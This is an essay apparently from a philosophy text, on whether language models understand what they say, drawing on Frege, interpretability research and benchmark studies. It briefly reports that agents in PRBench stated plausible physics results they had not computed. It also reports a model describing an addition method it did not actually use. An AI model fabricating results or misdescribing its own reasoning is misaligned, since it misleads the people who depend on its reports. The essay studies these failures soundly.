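On this view, attributing beliefs and desires to a model is justified when it helps us predict what the model will do. Suppose a coding agent runs a test, sees it fail, and opens the file that contains the error. We can predict its next step by assuming that it wants the test to pass and believes the error is in that file. We could not in practice predict the step from the network's billions of weights. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the long plans of such agents as striking new evidence for these attributions.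 They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, leaving both with nothing if it is rejected. ChatGPT running on GPT-3 proposed more generous divisions if it had already played the responder, while GPT-4's proposals did not change.

Several things count against attributing beliefs and desires to these systems. Users set an agent's goals, and many agents begin each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious objection is instability, since a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it by saying things it doesn't believe. The second suggestion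 is a problem for interpretationists, who attribute beliefs and desires in order to predict what the model will say. If they explain every inconsistency as a lie, their attributions no longer predict this.

For these reasons, Goldstein and Levinstein do not decide whether models have beliefs and desires. They expect the question to be easier to answer for representationalists, who hold that a belief is an internal state with the right content and causal role, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model.

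### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz base their hierarchy of three kinds of understanding on findings like these. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected.

In one use of the term, conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and responded strongly to nothing else. They found this direction, or feature, with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge. Because the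 setting was so far outside the normal range, the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, such as when a user asks for directions. Researchers still debate whether autoencoders reliably find the features that a model uses.

A model has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects concepts in ways that reflect facts. In an idealised example, the small network that follows attention in a layer receives the direction for "Golden Gate Bridge" and adds 0.9 times the direction for "in San Francisco" and 0.8 times the direction for "designed by Joseph Strauss", so its weights store both facts. Othello-GPT goes beyond storing fixed facts because it updates its representation of the board with every move.

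Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that connects them. The main example is a small transformer that Nanda and other colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, in which we subtract 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on others, as we would expect if it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers had penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions.

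They found that the network treats numbers as rotations of a circle. For each possible answer c to a + b, its score is roughly a sum over several frequencies k:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, gives cos(2πk) = 1 at every frequency k. The wrong answer 14 scores almost as high at k = 1 (0.998) but only 0.44 at k = 20, where another wrong answer, 19, scores 0.93. The network combines five frequencies, which gives the right answer a clearly higher total than any other. The researchers disabled this mechanism in one test and everything except the mechanism in another, and found that it developed alongside the memorised answers before those faded.

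Beckmann and Queloz are right that this network does more than recall examples, but it is less clear that it understands anything about numbers. If we double every number in the table, subtracting 113 where necessary, then 55 becomes 110, 71 becomes 29 and 13 becomes 26, and 110 + 29 equals 26 in this arithmetic. The full table of sums stays the same, so the network could not learn from it which token stands for 55 and which for 110. The network resembles Frege's player, who could derive theorem 71 without knowing what its signs meant. A model also trained on text about prices and dates has more evidence of which number each token stands for.

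### Several mechanisms at once

Large models also calculate sums, but less elegantly. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One mechanism estimates that the sum is about 92, another works out that the last digit is 5, and a third that the sum ends in 95. Together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model says that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. That method justifies the answer, but the model didn't use it. By Frege's standard, then, this kind of explanation is not evidence that the model inferred its answer.

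Beckmann and Queloz call this arrangement a "motley mix" of mechanisms. A model may complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" partly because "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, and partly because "Michael Jordan" makes basketball more likely. Shallow mechanisms can also override deeper ones. Researchers found a mechanism in one model that handles the logical form of simple arguments correctly, but the model was still less likely to accept an argument from "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions" than an equally valid argument with plausible premises.

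Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated some of these mechanisms by removing weights that matter for only a few inputs. The models then became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage they were given. This counts against the claim that models only recall their training text. It also means that a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

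Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too. But they think that people, unlike models, can notice and override a shortcut, and look for a few principles that explain many facts. On their account, a model may understand something and still not deserve the trust we would give a person who understood it.

### Could an activation play the part of a Fregean sense?

In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Martin Schüle lists eight properties that Frege attributes to senses. For example, a name can have a sense but no reference, and many people can share a sense. Schüle's description of a model's representations can be compared with this list. A vector gets its significance only from its relations to other vectors, and a word's vector changes with its context. Models with similar training tend to develop similar representations, and anyone with access can inspect them,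 so they aren't private in the way Frege takes ideas to be.

A model's vectors resemble Fregean senses in some respects. A model has a vector for "Odysseus" whether or not he existed, and different vectors for "morning star" and "evening star". Frege's argument about brain processes rules out identifying an activation with a sense. But activations could still play the role of senses in the model's processing if they differed when, and only when, the senses differed.

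The states that researchers have found so far don't fit this pattern neatly. Whole activation vectors are too fine-grained, since a model that is sensitive to style will give *Pferd* and *Ross* different vectors, although for Frege the choice between them makes no difference to the thought. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is too coarse-grained, since it responds both to "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and to a description of the bridge by its colour. Someone could understand both descriptions without realising that they refer to the same bridge, so by Frege's test they differ in sense. The feature is therefore closer to a label for the bridge itself.

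Translation offers better evidence of internal states at the level of thoughts. Anthropic's researchers found that, in the model that computed 36 + 59, the same core features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, while separate mechanisms produce the words of each language. This resembles the ability to recognise the same claim in "Es regnet" and "It is raining". But these features stand for concepts, which are at most parts of thoughts.

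A neuron does not become something two people can grasp, in Frege's sense, just because anyone with the right equipment can examine it. For Frege, people share a thought when one can accept what another denies. Similar activations may help explain how two models could share a thought, but their disagreement must be about the thought, not the activations.

### From content to a thought

Having content is much less demanding than grasping a thought. The cells that detect edges have content on most of these theories, but nobody supposes they understand what an edge is. Othello-GPT has a state that represents D6 as "yours", and the state can be mistaken. But the network can't ask whether D6 is "yours", deny it, or treat it as a reason for anything except its prediction of the next move. If we alter the state, the network predicts moves that fit the altered position, and we have no evidence that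 it could notice a conflict between that position and the moves it was given.

On Ricketts's account, a thinker must be able to carry the same thought from a question to an assertion or a denial. Researchers could look for this ability with existing methods. Suppose a model reads an inspection report and has to say whether a bridge is safe. Researchers could look for a state that represents the bridge as safe, and check whether it is present when the model considers the question, when it rejects the claim and when it draws a conclusion from the claim. They would also need to find a second state that marks whether the model accepts the claim. If altering the evidence in the report changed only the second state, and the model's answer and later inferences changed to match, it would be much harder to argue that the model's states had content but the model did not grasp the thought.

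## Which tests separate understanding from reproduction?

Ned Block's imagined machine, Blockhead, looks up every reply in a table of all typed conversations of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. It would pass any hour-long test of conversation, including Alan Turing's, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Yet it seems to understand nothing, so Block offered it as a counterexample to Turing's test.

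Language models can't work by looking up stored sentences, because there are too many possible sentences. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 tokens. A training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ of them, one starting at each token. Most of the 10⁹⁴ strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10²⁰ sensible strings, and the training text would contain at most one in ten million of them. A model that can handle sensible strings in general, and not only the common ones, must therefore do something other than look them up.

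Producing new sentences rules out pure lookup, but not shallow generalisation. A program with the template "___ was born in ___ in ___" and a list of 1,000 entries for each gap can print a billion sentences, nearly all of them new, without understanding any of them.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements, while EQUATION calculates d = ½gt². Only EQUATION can make a prediction for a time that isn't in the table. Yet on one assessment, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with test scores would therefore rank LOOK-UP higher.

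A third system shows why new questions aren't always enough. Suppose it stores the distance fallen after each whole second up to 5 and draws straight lines between the entries. For 2.5 seconds it predicts 31.9 metres, close to the formula's 30.6. For 10 seconds it extends the last line and predicts 343 metres, but the formula gives 490. A good test therefore has to go well beyond the training examples, to cases that a shallow method would get wrong. We know which cases those are for falling objects, but we often don't for a model trained on much of the internet.

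### The same thought in other words

On the account drawn from Ricketts, a thinker can recognise the same claim in different words. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5. The researchers asked the model simple questions, such as what year Friedrich Schiller was born. They also had it paraphrase each type of question in English or translate it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, then asked it the new version in a separate query. Because the model had produced the rewording itself, the researchers could assume it treated the two versions as equivalent.

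They scored consistency as the proportion of questions that received the same answer both times, right or wrong. A model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and "Marrakesch" in German is wrong but consistent. Because the model's output is partly random, they also repeated the original English questions for comparison. For questions about Olympic medallists in downhill skiing, the answers matched 88.9% of the time when the wording was identical but only 61.5% of the time when it was paraphrased. For the women's bronze in 1988, the model named Brigitte Oertli in reply to one version of the question and Karin Dedler in reply to the other.

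Poor translation explains little of this inconsistency. On four standard language tests, the researchers replaced the model's translations of the test material with reference translations, and consistency fell in six of seven comparisons. The model was also more consistent when its English answer was right. A model can learn the same fact separately from English and German texts, so matching correct answers don't show that it connects the two. Matching mistakes are better evidence of a connection, and GPT-3.5 produced fewer of them. On questions about Dutch writers, it also scored almost 4 percentage points higher in Dutch than its average across the languages.

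Ohmer and colleagues call their rewordings "senses", but acknowledge that this is a loose use of Frege's term. As Frege uses it, a faithful translation has the same sense as the original. A fair test has to avoid pairs such as "morning star" and "evening star", about which a person can reasonably give different answers, and most of the questions in the experiment avoid such pairs.

The researchers didn't give their questions to people. They appeal to what we would expect of a colleague fluent in two languages. That expectation seems right for facts she knows well. If she were guessing at a medallist, she might name different skiers on different days. But then she would also be inconsistent when the wording was identical, and GPT-3.5 mostly wasn't, so its failure doesn't look like ordinary human uncertainty.

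GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and newer results on wording are more favourable. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked each question in two ways, one close to the article's wording and one more natural, and found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical comparisons. However, they compared overall scores, and GPT-3.5's overall scores were also fairly stable on most factual questions even though its individual answers changed. They also did not compare languages, so their study updates only part of the earlier one.

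They also applied a stricter standard, under which a model knows a fact only if it usually answers four questions about it correctly, two with the fact in its original order and two with it reversed. The strongest models failed this standard for 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately, but for only 11–12% when they could first write out intermediate steps (which the researchers call "thinking").

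### The reversal curse

We expect someone who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother to know that Tom Cruise is her son. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models often fail to make this inference, and called the failure the reversal curse. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment in which they trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave the models the description, her name was no more probable than random words.

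*The Reversal Curse* (2023) also tested facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. Its developers may have trained it to avoid revealing personal information, which could have lowered that score. But base models from the Llama-1 family, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

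Swapping two terms in a sentence can change the claim. "Whales are mammals" doesn't imply that mammals are whales. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a proper reversal using an inverse relation. If A stands in relation R to B, then B stands in relation R⁻¹ to A. For example, the inverse of "is a parent of" is "is a child of".

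When one sentence is a proper inverse of the other, the two express the same thought by Frege's test, since anyone who understands both must accept both or neither. GPT-4's failure doesn't establish that it hadn't grasped the thought, because the researchers asked who someone's mother or son was. Frege regarded such questions as incomplete sentences that don't express a thought. Completing one requires recalling a name as well as grasping the thought. The question "Is Tom Cruise Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" would be a fairer test of grasping because it contains the whole thought.

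The 2026 study comes close to this test by also asking its questions in multiple-choice form. On facts it had evidently stored, GPT-5 without thinking answered 82.9% of questions correctly in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. In the multiple-choice version, reversed questions were easier than the originals for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise the reversed fact but have trouble recalling it.

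People have similar trouble. Someone may be unable to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet pick out Oasis from a list. She may also feel that the name is on the tip of her tongue and recall it by thinking about related things. So what remains of the reversal curse in strong models looks much like a familiar weakness of human memory. The experiment with invented celebrities is harder to explain this way, because the models showed no sign of having learned the reversed fact.

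Changes to training can remove the reversal curse, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) suggests that they may not unify the model's knowledge. Models in the study learned to answer in reverse only if training made them predict the name that the question asks for. Their activations then seemed to contain a separate entry for the fact in each direction. A model could therefore pass a reversal test because it had learned both answers, much as GPT-3.5 could have learned one fact separately in two languages.

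### Contradiction and inference

In one of the standard tests that Ohmer and colleagues used, a model must say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the speaker of the first sentence says she was so frustrated that she ended up talking to a man again, and the second sentence is "I haven't spoken to him again." GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in English and German only 51.2% of the time.

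A further experiment suggests that most of this inconsistency came from how the model interpreted the task rather than from a failure to recognise contradictions. The model kept its verdict 88.5% of the time when the researchers translated only the sentence pairs and left the instructions in English, but only 57.9% of the time when they translated only the instructions. People who misunderstand an exam question also get low marks for things they know, although a translated instruction would rarely confuse a fluent bilingual.

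A good test of inference changes the subject matter but keeps the logical form. The inference from "If A, then B" and "A" to "B" is valid whether A is about apples or bridges. A system that has only learned to associate familiar conclusions with familiar premises should do badly when the content is unfamiliar. Millière and Buckner report that models that can solve advanced mathematical problems may still fail on variants of simple puzzles, such as which is heavier, a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers. A model trained on many copies of a famous puzzle may give the famous answer even after someone has changed the question.

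But content affects people's reasoning as well. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. They also find it easier to check a rule about under-age drinkers than a rule of the same logical form about letters and numbers. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that models make similar errors on several such tasks. People also took longer to solve the problems on which the models were less confident.

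If these errors don't show that people cannot infer, they don't show that models cannot either. But the comparison doesn't show that models do infer. Frege held that to infer, a thinker must accept a conclusion because of her premises, and Paul Boghossian has defended a similar condition, that she must take the premises to support the conclusion. Two systems could make the same errors while only one met this condition. To tell whether a system meets it, we need evidence of what produces its answers, which the score alone doesn't provide.

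### The generality constraint

Someone who can think that Nero is cruel and that Agrippina is patient can also think that Nero is patient. Gareth Evans's generality constraint makes this a condition on having thoughts at all: whoever can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. This is because a person uses one ability in every thought about Nero and another in every thought that someone is patient. A creature that could think of only Agrippina as patient wouldn't have the concept of patience.

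Block's machine could satisfy the constraint in its behaviour, since its table contains every combination. But each entry is independent of the others, so if we deleted every conversation in which Nero is patient, the machine's other replies would stay the same. If a person lost one combination, we would expect her to lose others too, because she uses the same abilities in all of them.

It is easy to test whether a language model can combine words, and almost any chat model can write "Nero was patient" and a story to go with it. Evans's constraint also requires that a person who thinks that Nero was patient be able to see what would follow from it. A useful test would combine a subject and a property that never occur together in the training text, then check whether the model can infer what follows. If a user says that her tortoise plays chess, a model that has grasped this should conclude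 that at least one tortoise knows how a bishop moves.

Researchers use small artificial languages to control which combinations appear in a network's training data, because commercial models are trained on too much text for this kind of control. They might train a network on sentences in which "hedgehog" is always the subject, then test it on sentences in which "hedgehog" is the object. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures. In the original tests, they failed almost completely with new structures, such as longer chains of phrases like "the cup on the table in the house". Later work traced part of this failure to accidental features of the tests, and transformers did much better once researchers removed those features.

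People aren't perfectly systematic either. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, so that it learned to infer the rules of a new one from a few examples. It was as accurate as human participants and made similar mistakes. Critics showed that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions of a pattern than it had seen in training. Evans's constraint concerns what a thinker is able to think, and occasional mistakes don't count against that ability. A sharp limit on the number of repetitions counts more against it, because someone who has understood "do it three times" should have no difficulty with "do it nine times".

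### Potemkin understanding

If having a concept means being able to apply it to new things, reciting a definition isn't enough. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for models that could define a concept but not use it. They named this failure after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

They begin with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so a few questions will reveal it. To state this generally, they represent a way of interpreting a concept as a function f, which assigns 1 to every text that uses the concept correctly according to that interpretation, and 0 to every other text. The correct interpretation is f\*. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a human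 being might have,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*

No person who misunderstands the concept would answer all the questions in S correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but still misunderstands the concept (f ≠ f\*). The exam would then be valid for people but not for models, because models could misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do.

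The researchers used definitions as keystones. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of a concept, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. In a separate test of incoherence, each model produced an example or a non-example and later classified it. The table gives results for four models.

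| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

The researchers doubled the error rates for classifying and incoherence so that guessing would score 1. GPT-4o's classification score of 0.53 therefore means that it misclassified about 27% of the examples, which is still high for a model that had just given the correct definition.

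DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, almost always agreed with its own examples, yet it misapplied the concepts about as often as the others did. A model can therefore avoid contradicting itself without having the right concept. A person who always writes haiku with 5, 8 and 5 syllables is also consistent but wrong, though unlike the model, she wouldn't first define haiku correctly.

Mancoridis and colleagues list mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but their study included no human participants. Their best example is convincing. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme. A model receives tokens, not sounds, which might explain some bad rhymes but not how the model could recognise its mistake afterwards.

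Other tasks are less clear. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but can't write a line of iambic pentameter. The researchers had to hire behavioural scientists to decide which online posts showed a psychological bias. In another part of the study, Claude 3.5 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered correctly that they were third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. Many people who know what a cousin is would get that wrong too. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't say how much of the failure is specific to models.

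Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of these tests on current models, so the rates describe systems that are now well out of date. Two studies from 2026 examine related failures. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered definitions of technical terms and checked whether models noticed. The models unanimously accepted 69 of the altered definitions. Both reasoning models accepted another 78 that at least one simpler model had rejected. One altered definition described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but omitted the requirement that the failure be in the primary component. Sometimes a reasoning model mentioned the problem in its written steps but still accepted the definition.

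People also miss errors in familiar material. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. But a person who says aloud that it was Noah doesn't usually then answer "two". The models that mentioned the problem and then ignored it come closer to failing Frege's condition on inference, because they didn't use what they had written as a reason for their verdict.

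The second study, *PRBench* (2026), had AI agents reproduce the results of physics papers. The agents often showed a good grasp of the method and wrote complete programs, but their numbers were wrong. Some reported plausible results they hadn't computed. A capable student can also understand a paper and fail to reproduce it, so the wrong numbers are weak evidence of misunderstanding. The invented results are more relevant to honesty than to understanding, since a student who made them up would be dishonest whether or not she understood the paper.

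### What does a new proof show?

Research mathematics is a difficult case for sceptics, because a model can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. For *Gödel Test* (2025), researchers gave GPT-5 conjectures of their own that they thought were fairly easy. One was about an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal solution but may break some of the constraints. The number ε measures how far the solution may fall short of the best possible value, p depends on the type of constraint, and β measures how badly the solution may break the constraints. The researchers had conjectured that β is about log₁₊ₚ(1/ε). GPT-5 gave a proof for a different value:

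β ≈ log₁₊₁/ₚ(1/ε)

With ε = 0.01 and p = 1, both formulas give 6.6. With p = 3, the researchers' formula gives 3.3 and GPT-5's gives 16. The researchers decided that GPT-5's formula made more sense, because β should increase with p.

They judged the proof basically correct, although one step was false. GPT-5 had written

f(OPT) − f(Sₗ) ≤ (p/(p+1))ˡ f(OPT) ≤ e^(−l/(p+1)) f(OPT) ≤ ε f(OPT)

Here f(OPT) is the best possible value and f(Sₗ) is the value of the algorithm's solution after l rounds. If p = 1, ε = 0.01 and l = 7, the second expression is 0.0078 times f(OPT) and the third is 0.030 times f(OPT). The last step then requires 0.030 to be at most 0.01, which is false. The result still holds without the exponential step, because the second expression is already below 0.01 times f(OPT).

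Replacing a power with an exponential is standard in proofs of this kind, and GPT-5 seems to have done it out of something like habit. Mathematicians make such slips too. GPT-5 also missed that, for p = 1, its result was the same as one already in the literature. With ε = 0.01, both results allow a β of 7, but GPT-5's comparison used a looser version of its own result, which allows 10.

The fact that GPT-5's formula differed from the conjecture does not by itself show understanding. A mathematician might have seen first that β should increase with p and corrected the formula for that reason, but solving (p/(p+1))ˡ ≤ ε for l gives the same formula, so GPT-5 may simply have followed the algebra. It would be more informative to ask it, in a separate conversation and without the proof, whether β should increase or decrease with p, and why. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its mistakes don't show how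 well current models prove theorems, but a correct proof will still be hard to interpret however good the models become.

A model can also write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that software can check every step. The software would have rejected the false inequality. A proof that passes is valid beyond reasonable doubt, but Frege's imagined player could also produce one without knowing what the signs meant. Formal proofs fit his example better than ordinary ones do, because the software checks only whether each move follows the rules.

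Still, a player who tried moves at random would almost certainly never finish. If a proof has 50 steps and each step allows 100 possible moves, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try. A system that regularly finds long proofs must have some way of telling which moves are promising, so reproduction in the simple sense is very unlikely. It doesn't follow that the system knows what the theorem is about, since Frege's player would need the same skill.

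Translating an ordinary theorem into a formal one is better evidence of grasping the thought. The software can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. If someone asks for a proof about all whole numbers and the model proves the claim only for positive ones, the proof may still pass every check. A model that reliably chose the right formal statement for new problems would be preserving a thought across two very different notations. It would come even closer to meeting Ricketts's conditions if it could explain which assumptions the theorem needs, apply the theorem to a particular case, and withdraw an informal argument when someone found a counterexample.

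### Which kinds of understanding can a test reach?

Chen and colleagues distinguish two basic accounts of understanding. On ability-based accounts, understanding something means being able to do certain things, such as predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On model-based accounts, it means having the right internal representations or procedures. A test samples abilities directly, but a good score is only indirect evidence of the right representations or procedures.

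Readers of Frege disagree in a similar way, since only deflationary readers think that grasping a thought consists in having abilities. But even they shouldn't identify it with a test score, because these abilities extend to indefinitely many questions that nobody has asked. In practice, researchers likewise attribute general abilities based on a few hundred questions, and they need some reason to think that performance on other questions would be similar.

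A high mark in a law exam is good evidence that a human candidate can handle cases that weren't in the exam, because we know roughly how people learn law. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but we can't assume its score predicts as much about what else it can do. Evidence from inside a model can help, since it may show whether the process that produced the right answers would also work on other problems.

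We also have to decide which system we are testing. If a model proposes proofs, a program checks them and a mathematician chooses which attempts to pursue, the result shows what the three can do together. Chen and colleagues call this a distributed system and point out that it may understand something that none of its parts understands alone.

Some proposed requirements for understanding cannot be tested this way. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient named Alex from months of conversation. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. If we say that the system understands only the first Alex, our reason is its history, but it would answer our questions the same way whichever Alex it had talked to. The same problem arises if understanding love or grief requires having felt it. Chen and colleagues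 note that there is no widely accepted way to measure experience, and a system could describe grief perfectly in every test whether or not it had felt it.

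## Does understanding require consciousness or a living body?

Some philosophers argue that no amount of competence could show that a machine understands. One argument is that understanding depends on conscious experience, and another is that it depends on the life people share with one another. If either is right, a language model could pass every test in the previous section without understanding anything.

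The first argument concerns phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience such as tasting coffee or being in pain. Philosophers distinguish this from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether models can detect their own internal states. It suggests that its results could be evidence of a form of access consciousness, but not directly of phenomenal consciousness. Whether any model has experiences is a separate question from whether understanding requires them.

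### Searle's connection principle

Ten years after the Chinese Room, Searle argued in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) that a state has intentionality of its own only if it is in principle accessible to consciousness. He called this the connection principle and set out the argument in steps in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

He first distinguishes real intentionality from intentionality that is only a manner of speaking. We can say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom, but if we meant this literally, we would have to say that everything has a mind. Unconscious beliefs, however, are real, so a man in dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado.

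Searle then claims that every intentional state has an "aspectual shape", meaning it represents a thing under some aspects and not others. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, or believe that a star is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star. Aspectual shape is close to Frege's sense, but Searle adds that the aspect must matter to the thinker from his own point of view.

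According to Searle, facts about behaviour can't give a state its aspectual shape, because anyone who looks for water is also looking for H₂O. Asking the man whether he wants H₂O doesn't help, since we would need to know what he means by "H₂O". Facts about neurons, described only as neurons, can't do it either. Yet while the man sleeps, the activity of neurons is all that is going on in his head. Searle concludes that the sleeping man's belief has an aspectual shape only because his brain can cause a conscious thought with that shape.

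It follows that a "zombie", a creature that behaves as we do but could never be conscious, has no intentional states. We could program it to say that it wants water and not H₂O, but there would be no fact about what it meant. Searle borrows this point from W. V. O. Quine, who argued that a speaker's behaviour is equally consistent with her word meaning "rabbit" or "stage in the life history of a rabbit". A language model that could not be conscious would also have no intentional states. It might have different vectors for "morning star" and "evening star", but neither vector would present the planet in any particular way.

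The step about neurons is the weakest. Searle accepts that facts about the brain are causally sufficient for facts about the mind, so someone who knew the right laws might work out from a man's neurons that he wanted water. Searle replies that this would still be an inference, because a description of neurons isn't a description of a desire. But a description of molecules isn't a description of a wave either, and the wave still consists of molecules. This difference in vocabulary doesn't show that neurons, or the vectors in a network, can't represent something under an aspect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), Robert Van Gulick also objected that Searle's notion of aspectual shape already includes consciousness. If we require only that a system represent a planet in one way and not another, we can't rule out unconscious systems so quickly.

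It is also unclear what "accessible in principle" means. Searle imagines people who have the brain state that goes with wanting water but can never become conscious of the desire. He says the desire is still accessible in principle, because the brain state can cause the conscious experience but something blocks it. Uriah Kriegel points out that if "could be conscious" means only that consciousness is metaphysically possible, the condition is too weak, since even an amoeba might meet it. A language model might then meet it too. If Searle instead means that the system must have the causal power to produce consciousness, we can't apply his principle to a model until we know what gives brains that power. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that his only argument is that he can think of no other way to distinguish original intentionality from a substitute.

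### Consciousness as the source of aboutness

Searle's view is an early version of the phenomenal intentionality theory. According to Kriegel's *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, the theory's guiding idea is that intentionality enters the world with a certain kind of conscious experience and can then be "passed around" to things that have no such experience. A printed map and a chatbot's sentence about Paris would both get their intentionality this way.

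The theory is therefore compatible with the view that a model's words refer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that even if Grindrod is right, drawing on Millikan, that a model's words have intentionality, it doesn't follow that the model has a mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of phenomenal intentionality theory. The weak version holds that conscious experience constitutes some intentional states, and the strong version that it constitutes all of them. Most supporters hold a moderate version, on which the other states depend at least partly on conscious ones. Kriegel, for example, thinks that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideally rational interpreter would attribute that content to it. This condition doesn't require a brain, so a model's internal states might meet it, but their content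 would still be derived from the interpreter's conscious states.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue for the theory by describing experience. When you see a red pen on a table, you see the red as belonging to a pen in a particular place, so the experience presents the world as being a certain way. They argue that a creature with the same experiences as you throughout its life would share your perceptual beliefs, and through them many of your other beliefs. At most, this argument establishes the weak version of the theory, that experience is one source of aboutness. It doesn't exclude other sources, such as the functions that training gives to a network's states.

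To rule out other sources of content, supporters of phenomenal intentionality usually argue that only consciousness can make content definite. Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. So 68 plus 57 is 125, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Someone who had only added numbers below 57 would have given the same answers whether she meant plus or quus. Her dispositions are finite too, so we could invent a similar operation that fits all of them. Woodward, discussing Angela Mendelovici's version of the theory, sets out the resulting objection that functional role theories cannot explain why our thoughts have definite contents. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality answer that thinking of plus feels different from thinking of quus.

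It is hard to see how a feeling could determine whether a thinker means plus or quus, since the feeling occurs at a particular moment and the difference between the two concerns numbers the thinker may never have considered. Another problem is that the argument claims that all the physical facts together leave content open and that consciousness settles it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, this leads to dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical. Anyone who rejects dualism must allow that physical facts can determine what a brain's states mean, and then needs another reason to deny that they can do so for a network.

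### Thinking without images

We can understand a sentence without forming a mental image of what it describes. A figure with a thousand sides and one with a million both look like circles when we imagine them, but we don't confuse them in thought. People with aphantasia, who report that they can't form mental images, still understand descriptions of places they have never seen. Robert Wilson reports thinking that George Bush was president while picturing one of Bush's speeches on television. After a short break he had the same thought again, without the picture or sound of the speech.

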